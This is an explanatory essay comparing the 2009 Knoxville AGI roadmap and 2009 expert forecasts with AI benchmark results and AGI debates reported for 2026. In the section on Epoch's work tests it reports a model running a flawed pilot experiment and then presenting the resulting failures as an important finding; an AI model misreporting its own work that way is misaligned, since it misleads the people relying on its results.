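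A technology roadmap is usually a line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed result. The group had no agreed result, and every research programme started from a different place. They chose a newborn child as the starting point and Nilsson's criterion, that machines could do most of the jobs people do for pay, as the destination. They then drew a map between the two, with each of its two axes based on a theory of how children develop. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's reaching and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other followed Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people, such as speech, help with tasks slightly beyond them, and tools like books and calculators. Tests would be points on this map, and researchers could move between them by any route.

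### What the group required of a machine

John Laird, an organiser of the earlier workshops on human-level AI, and Robert Wray had already listed what a cognitive architecture would need. The Knoxville group adopted their list with small changes. Eight items describe the machine's situation. For example, its environment contains many kinds of interacting objects, other agents affect its performance, its tasks can be new, its computing power is limited, and it exists for a long time. The group added that the environment must be open, so that a machine cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events.

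Another twelve items describe the machine itself. It should be able to use symbols, hold large amounts of varied knowledge, keep beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, know something about its own thinking, and learn continually.

The first requirement on the list, and the most important for strong AI, is that a machine can take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks. The Knoxville group thought a machine's structure might change dramatically as it developed, and objected only to a programmer changing it. Deep Blue fails this requirement, and so does Watson, whose engineers needed new components and training questions to adapt it to medicine.

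Today's language models meet it better than anything that existed in 2009, since a user can describe a new task in a sentence. They do worse on continual learning, because a model's connection strengths usually stay fixed while people use it. What it learns during one job is lost unless it keeps notes or its developers train it again.

The group then listed 14 areas of competence.

| Area | Some of the abilities it covers |
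|---|---|
| Perception | Sight, hearing, touch, smell, sensing one's own posture |
| Memory | Holding things in mind, recalling particular events |
| Attention | Attending to sights, sounds and people |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition, behaving appropriately |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, physical and social plans |
| Motivation | Setting subgoals, putting off a reward |
| Actuation | Physical skills, using tools, finding the way |
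| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, causes and effects |
| Communication | Speech, gestures, pictures, diagrams, music |
| Learning | By imitation, reward, conversation, reading or experiment |
| Emotion | Recognising, expressing and controlling it |
| Modelling self and others | Working out what somebody else believes |
| Building and creation | Making objects, forming new concepts |
| Quantitative | Counting, measuring, simple arithmetic |

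The roadmap called its list intuitive rather than rigorous and used it mainly as a precaution. People who start from a particular testing environment tend to choose tasks that suit it, and a broad list makes the gaps in their choices visible.

They also refused to put the areas in order, because that would have favoured some research programmes over others. Researchers in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) often assumed that seeing and moving had to come before language and reasoning, while those working with logic preferred to start with language. Deep learning later succeeded first with pictures, then with language and much of reasoning, and last with movement.

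### The scenarios

A scenario combined a set of tasks with the environment in which a machine would do them. The group insisted on specifying both because much of what works in one environment can fail in another. For example, the designers of cars that drove themselves across a desert had to reconsider many of the subtasks when the next competition took place on city streets.

In general video-game learning, a program would get the same picture, sound and controller as a human player. It would have no access to the game's internal workings and would have to discover by experiment what the game was about. The testers would convert every game's score into the same signal of pleasure or pain, and measure both how long the program took to learn and how well it played. The program's developers would not know some of the games before the test. The group expected to begin with something easier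 than Pong, which "might itself prove too challenging a starting point", and to finish with three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*.

The preschool scenario puts a robot, or a character in a virtual world, among blocks, balls and people to talk to. It follows Turing's 1950 suggestion that programmers try to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. A major advantage is that psychologists already have many tests for young children. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. The machine must say where Sam will think the ball is. In a test for robots, a teacher bends the robot's body into a pose, and the robot must stand up straight and then resume the pose.

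In the reading test, a machine would work through the primary-school curriculum and take the same assessments as the pupils. The earliest books are harder for machines than they look, because much of the story is in the pictures. The reader has to match characters in the text to figures on the page and recognise an action from a single still image. By the end of the curriculum, pupils judge whether a book is fair or misleading and what its author was trying to do, which the group thought was new to researchers in language processing.

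Story and scene comprehension also starts with pictures or text, but the machine has to turn one into the other. It might watch a cartoon and tell the story in words, or read a story and present it as a film sequence. Testers could give children the same material and compare the results.

In the school scenario, a machine would join a real high-school class as a figure on a large screen. Software would translate the lesson into symbols, and hidden people would do whatever the software could not, so that researchers could study learning without first solving vision and speech. The machine would have to progress through the textbook from simple problems to advanced ones, using the techniques the book teaches. Testers would look at how it approached problems, what the other pupils thought of it, and whether its presence helped them learn.

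The Wozniak test is named after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who had doubted that a robot could ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot starts at the front door of a volunteer who has no connection with the team. It must knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. It should know what to do if it has come to the wrong door or isn't wanted there, and it should be able to improvise, for example by knowing that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

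Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could make coffee in most homes after a week of practice in several. They also thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat on. A team could store a description of every coffee maker ever sold, but not the right movements for every kitchen, so the only practical solution would be a robot that could learn household chores in general.

The article refers to seven scenarios but describes six. The map shows a seventh milestone, "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)", at the destination. The Wozniak test is a special case of that milestone, since making coffee is one of the thousands of jobs that people do.

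### The "big switch statement"

Developers could pass any list of tests without building anything general. They could write a separate narrow program for each task and select between them with a switch statement, an instruction that chooses one of several branches of a program according to some value. This is much the same as MIRI's "Kludge AI".

Adams and colleagues replied that many of the competences involve learning and generalising, so even the separate programs would have to be able to learn a great deal. This reply is correct but not very strong, because a program can learn a lot within one kind of task and nothing outside it, as Watson did. Their advice on choosing tasks was a better defence. They wanted a few dozen broad, related tasks in surroundings that nobody had fixed in advance, such as any preschool or any textbook. Developers cannot write a branch for a task they don't know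 about. Adams and colleagues did not rule out the view, held by some people, that human intelligence is itself well approximated by a big switch statement, but they did not want to encourage research along those lines.

Chollet's complaint about the stored procedures in language models is a descendant of this objection, except that nobody wrote the branches.

The group offered a rule of thumb for measuring overall progress. Good performance on tasks covering 25% of the competence areas (about 4 of 14), in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50% (7 areas), a system's builders could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% (about 13) they could say they were almost there. The group did not claim that the rule was precise, and admitted that its list of areas was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence.

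### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Video games were the first scenario to see real progress. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, using the same network design for each. It did about as well as a professional games tester on more than half of them. It needed about 38 days' worth of play to learn each game and started each one from nothing, whereas a person who had just learned 48 games would find the next one easier.

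ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to what the Knoxville group wanted. It consists of 135 small, abstract games without instructions. A player must explore, infer the rules and work out what counts as winning. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that humans score 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%.

The human score of 100% means that every game is possible for people, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and got one attempt at each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too hard, and kept only those that at least two people finished. In the published records for 25 of the games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Twelve of the fourteen people who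 tried one game failed to finish it.

The score also depends on efficiency. The foundation sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it, and a system that needs more loses marks. Because this baseline excludes players who got stuck, it is a higher standard than the average person reaches. OpenAI estimated in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%.

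Machines have two scores because they are tested in two ways. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the written notes it selects to carry from one request to the next. In the other, the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and a method called compaction condenses long histories to fit. The table combines figures from several of the foundation's reports with those in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

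| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | about 80% | 97.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two setups. TNW, which had made the same mistake, pointed out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large increase.

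The provider adapter column seems the better one to compare with people, because human testers remembered what they had just been thinking. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), thinks it unfair to use software written for this test, but fair to use general settings available to every customer. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too. In both columns, the best models now score higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, but that estimate comes from the public games, while the models' scores in the table come mostly from games the foundation keeps private.

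The models also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes show some of how it does this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used it to track the state of play and plan ahead. Laird and Wray's list required a machine to use symbols, and Astra, a neural network, made up its own.

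The cost of the best run also fell, from about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra to about $4,100 for GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half months later, according to an ARC Prize announcement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These results cover most of what made the video-game scenario difficult in 2009, which was learning an unfamiliar game by trying things out. But the games are turn-based, so they don't require fast reactions, and they always respond to the same action in the same way. Models have also improved at longer commercial games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Faisal reports that the foundation is preparing a fourth ARC test for early 2027, which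 will require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering existing rules.

### Preschool, reading and school

Machines can now do most of the verbal half of the preschool scenario. Michal Kosinski of Stanford found that GPT-4, released in 2023, solved three-quarters of a set of problems like the one about Sam and the ball, about as many as six-year-olds do. Critics showed that small changes to these stories, such as making the container transparent, could make the models of that time answer wrongly, so part of the success may have come from familiarity with a famous test. The physical half, in which a robot stacks blocks and kicks balls with children, depends on progress in robotics.

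Machines have probably mastered reading more completely than any other scenario. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing half of the SAT, better than 93% of test takers. Later models also accept pictures, which the early reading books require, and can comment on an author's purpose or fairness, the ability that the Knoxville group thought was new.

School exams are no longer a useful test of the best models. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But the school scenario was meant to test learning. The machine would start with a few basic concepts and learn the rest over months from the textbook and the teacher, alongside other pupils. A model that already knows the contents of every textbook cannot show that it learned anything in class.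 Testing that would require teaching it a subject that did not exist when it was trained, then checking weeks later what it remembered. The ARC games do the first part of this on a tiny scale.

### Coffee in a strange kitchen

In January 2024 the American company Figure showed a humanoid robot making coffee after ten hours of training on videos of people doing it. The robot put a capsule into a familiar machine and pressed a button, which is roughly what the Wozniak test is meant to exclude. A year later, robots from another company, Physical Intelligence, did something much closer to the test when they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they did not always succeed.

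General-purpose models have started to control robots too. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 directed robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. The announcement also says the model improved even on robotics tasks it had never trained for. On RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

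These gains are impressive, but a robot that scores 41% on a benchmark is still far from coping with most people's kitchens. In 2009 the researchers saw difficulty at every step of the test, including understanding the householder's speech and knowing how a percolator works. Language models have removed much of that difficulty. The main remaining problem is handling unfamiliar objects reliably, including a full cup.

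### Paid work

The roadmap's end goal was Nilsson's criterion, which people have now started to test directly on office work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

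A piece of work that meets 65% of the criteria still fails, because a manager would send it back. The models also tended to meet the easier criteria. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding. Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the tasks because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

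In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came nearest, averaging about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The models often stopped at their first attempt and preferred their own work to better work by people. The rise from 65% to 82% between two versions of one model is large, though the October and November averages may not cover quite the same work, because Epoch stops using tasks once models can do them.

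The two leaders roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its real tasks, so benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to how well a model does a job. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from users' reactions, writing that Astra 6.2 can solve very hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

The tasks come from Epoch, one small research organisation, whose standards may be higher than most employers'. But its work is mostly research, writing and data analysis on a computer, which should suit language models better than most occupations on Nilsson's list. If the models cannot yet replace a researcher at Epoch, they also cannot replace a roofer's helper, one of the occupations on that list.

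### An uneven profile

The best models of late 2026 score surprisingly well by the Knoxville rule of thumb. They do reasonably well in some part of nearly every area except actuation, which on a generous reading is 13 of 14, or "almost there". On a strict reading, which requires the particular abilities within each area, they lose marks for touch, for recalling their own past experiences and for learning through practice, and the total might be nearer half. The rule also counts every area equally, so a machine without usable hands loses only a fourteenth of the marks, though it could not do a large share of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

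In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and many co-authors published a more exact profile in "A Definition of AGI". The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Instead of Piaget and Vygotsky, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results, and divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each.

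| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

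GPT-5's scores are consistent with how the scenarios have turned out. It got full marks for reading and mathematics but zero for storing what it had just experienced, which the school scenario requires. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, newer models would certainly score higher on reasoning. The ten abilities don't include physical skill, so a machine could score 100% and still fail the Wozniak test.

An average also hides gaps. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job, whatever their other scores. A reader's comment on Epoch's October article mentioned an alternative formula that penalises uneven profiles and reduces GPT-5's total from 57% to roughly 24%. The choice of formula matters here as much as the choice of weights did for universal intelligence.

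### The dispute of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman also predicted that people would look back on this as about the time AGI was created, perhaps with this model. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang made his announcement three days after the launch. It was his second of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026), and in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, though that does not make it false.

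On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's game to Nilsson's jobs. For some tests, including Turing's, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had tested Astra. The society also noted that OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The society warned against crediting one system with what a company's several systems can do between them, which is the same objection made to the big switch statement.

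Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026). Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would consider a system's ability to do eight of them strong evidence of generality. The list includes learning almost any new video game within hours and translating mathematical proofs into checkable form, but also writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus estimates that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

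Forrester, a market research firm, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write the Hendrycks definition and then turning to a list on which several items look more like superintelligence. Forrester has the order wrong, since Marcus and Brundage published their list in late 2024, almost a year before the definition. But it is right about the items. Very few people could write a Pulitzer-winning book, so a machine's failure to write one is weak evidence about whether it matches people in general.

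Other critics doubted that any score could settle the matter. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that there is no stable definition to judge the claim against. The ARC Prize Foundation called Astra a major advance but declined to call it AGI.

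Some of the scores were also in doubt. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different settings in search of the best figure. A draft of the announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% at launch. Both figures are genuine ARC Prize results, for two different levels of reasoning effort. The small difference hardly matters, but an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, found that Astra did no better than its predecessor on a general index of reasoning and fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

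Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold that each person has in mind.

| Source of the threshold | What a machine must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Reached with the first large language models |
| Ethan Mollick | Match most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | "Almost", in his view |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Reached only in closed, rule-bound games |
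| Hendrycks and co-authors | Match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | GPT-5 was at 57% in 2025 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do eight of ten very hard tasks | One or two, according to Marcus |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not reached, on Epoch's evidence |
| Nilsson | Be able to do most paid jobs | Not reached |

Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, assessed Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). From a single request, the model worked out how to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console and wrote six games for it, without public instructions. He calls it "jagged" because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. His definition of AGI excluded physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. If he had included them, his threshold would be close to Nilsson's, and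 Fable would be much further from it.

OpenAI's own threshold is the most awkward for Brockman. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is stricter than Nilsson's criterion that machines do the jobs acceptably. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) gives Astra's scores on tests of such work, including 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on multi-step business processes. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that Astra was AGI.

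## The forecasts of 2009 and what happened

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, his sociologist father, Ted, and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked 21 participants at the second AGI conference when they expected AGI. This was seventeen years before Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Mainstream researchers had been much more doubtful when they considered similar questions in an informal poll in 2006 and on a panel that met in February 2009.

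### The survey at the AGI conference

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the survey's four milestones as passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. For each, participants gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that a machine would reach it. Eleven of the 21 participants worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. The others included researchers at companies and independent organisations, an administrator at a nonprofit and a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research.

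According to *AGI-09 Survey* by AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, the median participant saw a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The page treats each participant's best guess as the date by which they saw a 50% chance, which seems to misread only one participant. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) reports that 15 of the 21 participants expected a machine to pass by the 2040s. Others answered "never" to some questions, most often the one about superhuman ability, but everyone gave at least a 10% chance that machines would reach some milestone within a few decades.

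Some participants asked which version of the Turing test the surveyors meant. The surveyors told them to assume an hour-long conversation, because chatbots might get through five minutes by trickery, as they had at Reading the year before.

Everyone agreed that no other milestone would come after superhuman ability, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One participant expected Nobel-quality science to come before the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide whatever it does better than people. Another thought the test required the same intelligence as Nobel-quality science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third thought the schoolwork might come first, through better language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

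### The doubters of 2006 and 2009

The earlier poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the 1956 meeting there. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never".

The question echoed the conjecture in the proposal for that meeting. Moor (2006) quotes the conjecture in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, his report on the anniversary. Two-fifths of respondents thought no computer would ever simulate all of human intelligence, though some may have accepted that it was possible in principle.

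The poll is weak evidence about expert opinion. Nobody knows how many people answered, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's view that many of them were probably college students. He also thought some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Someone persuaded by Searle could answer "never" for that reason and still expect machines to do every human job.

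The panel was much more distinguished. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set it up in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who published his paper on training neural networks with graphics processors later in 2009. Nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

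Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers start designing computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. The panel gave no dates. The group that studied these questions recommended explaining to the public "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable.

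The interim report does not explain why the panellists felt comfortable. It notes that AI researchers called their field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect slow progress but does little to show that an explosion could not happen later. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion". It is hard to see how the panellists could be confident that an event was unlikely before they had defined it.

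Their more practical advice has aged better. They wanted research on verifying how complex systems behave, and they warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day build malware that learned about its victims.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He adds that the field had not expected the success of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned.

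By 2026, many researchers were seriously worried about the possibility that the panel had played down. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Opinion remained divided about how fast it would go. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years of progress in two, while generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%.

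### Who answered, and what the question was

The AGI-09 participants were not a random sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be optimistic. Those who think the goal is close are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the participants had also thought about the problem more than most.

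A later poll suggests that selection mattered less than one might expect. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One group was the 100 most-cited authors in AI, who had no special attachment to AGI. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance as 2022, 2040 and 2075, almost exactly the same as those of the AGI-09 participants. Their milestone was also harder, since it was close to Nilsson's employment test. However, only 29 of the 100 replied, and people who thought the question silly may have been less likely to answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarises all the groups as expecting an even chance around 2040 to 2050.

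The wording probably explains more of the difference between the 2006 poll and the 2009 survey. The poll asked about "every aspect of human intelligence," a much stricter standard than an hour's conversation. It also offered ranges of years, so someone who expected this in 2060 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500.

Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless thought that their results broadly agreed with the 2006 poll, and that both showed many informed people expecting human-level AI around the middle of the century. The poll does not support this, because 82% of those who answered expected it to take more than fifty years, until after 2056, or never to happen. Their other comparison, an online survey by the futurist Bruce Klein in 2007, fits better. Most of its 888 respondents expected AI to surpass people within half a century, but the question came from an enthusiast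 and few respondents are likely to have been experts.

### The four milestones checked

**Schoolwork.** Machines had clearly passed this milestone by 2023, when GPT-4 outscored most SAT takers in reading and writing. They did so through advances in language processing, much as the third participant had expected. His reservation also still applies, since Toby Walsh remains confident that an eight-year-old can do simple things that GPT-6 Astra can't.

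**The Turing test.** In 2025, fifteen years before the median date, GPT-4.5 persuaded most judges that it was the human. That is early but within the range participants gave. A straight line between their 10% date of 2020 and their 50% date of 2040 gives about a 20% chance by 2025. But the longest conversations in the experiment lasted 15 minutes, so a strict reading of the hour-long test would leave the question open. The result gives some support to the two participants who thought the hard part would be pretending to be human, because GPT-4.5 usually lost until the researchers gave it a persona.

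**Nobel-quality science.** In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a doubtful case of a machine doing Nobel-quality science, because the prize went to the people who built AlphaFold and the program is narrow AI. A better case comes from mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. AI systems went on to solve other famous open problems that autumn.

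This happened far sooner than most experts had thought likely. About a year earlier, in 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel had estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of its experts put the chance at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%.

Hassabis had already argued in January 2026 that solving a problem somebody else has posed is not the highest kind of science. He wanted a machine that could produce a breakthrough conjecture, or a new theory of physics as Einstein did. This is a higher standard than the survey's, and he set it before the proofs, so it isn't an example of the AI effect. But much Nobel-winning work, including AlphaFold, solved known problems, so machines have reached the survey's milestone in mathematics at least.

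**Superhuman ability.** Machines far surpass people at many tasks, but few researchers think they do so in general. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). Some experts now expect it very soon. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reported that it might arrive as early as 2027, because AI was speeding up AI research.

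The survey's largest omission now looks like the lack of a milestone for ordinary work. One participant did predict that in thirty years, a date still thirteen years off, computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour. A reader of the 2009 survey would not have guessed that a machine could prove a theorem nobody else could prove and still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

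### Would more money have helped?

The surveyors also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The dates moved by only a few years. Because of a typing error, the question sometimes gave the amount as $1 billion, which may have reduced the effect. But the participants' comments suggest that many doubted any amount of money would help.

Researchers who doubted that more funding would speed progress thought it depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some thought a large increase in funding would slow the field down, as scholars turned to administration and getting rich. One worried that it would make the field corrupt and intolerant of dissent. Several pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had spent heavily on a single approach and failed, and recommended modest grants to many groups with different ideas. Goertzel and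 colleagues thought these answers were sincere, since the researchers would have gained most from the money.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft nevertheless invested more than $300 billion together in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report as calling the developers' investment commitments "unprecedented". Not all of this spending counts as research, because companies also use the data centres to serve their customers.

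The early history supports the participants on funding. Krizhevsky's network of 2012 ran on two graphics cards, and a small team at Google devised the transformer. The researchers who kept neural networks going through the 2000s, including Hinton and Bengio, relied partly on a modest Canadian programme, the kind of funding several participants had recommended. In 2009, $100 billion would probably have gone to methods other than neural networks. None of the specific techniques in the survey, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few participants, and probability theory had the most. Most participants favoured a design that combined many approaches.

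But the participants were wrong about the next stage. One wrote that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Once researchers had found a method that improved steadily with scale, much of the progress came from buying more computing power, with less new theory than expected. Selman had already attributed the success of neural networks largely to more data and computing power in his slides.

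### How the dates moved

Since 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators have regularly asked researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of all four rounds of the survey, and the table lists them alongside results from other surveys.

| Date of survey | Who answered | What the machine must do | Year of even chance |
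|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI-09 participants | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2013 | Most-cited AI authors | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Conference authors | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | Conference authors | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | Conference authors | The same | 2047 |
| 2024 | Conference authors | The same | 2042 |
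| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 |

The 2016 question was much stricter than the 2013 one, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic. The rows for 2016 to 2024 are easier to compare. The date hardly moved for six years, then fell by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a prediction website, the median date for the first general AI system fell even further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

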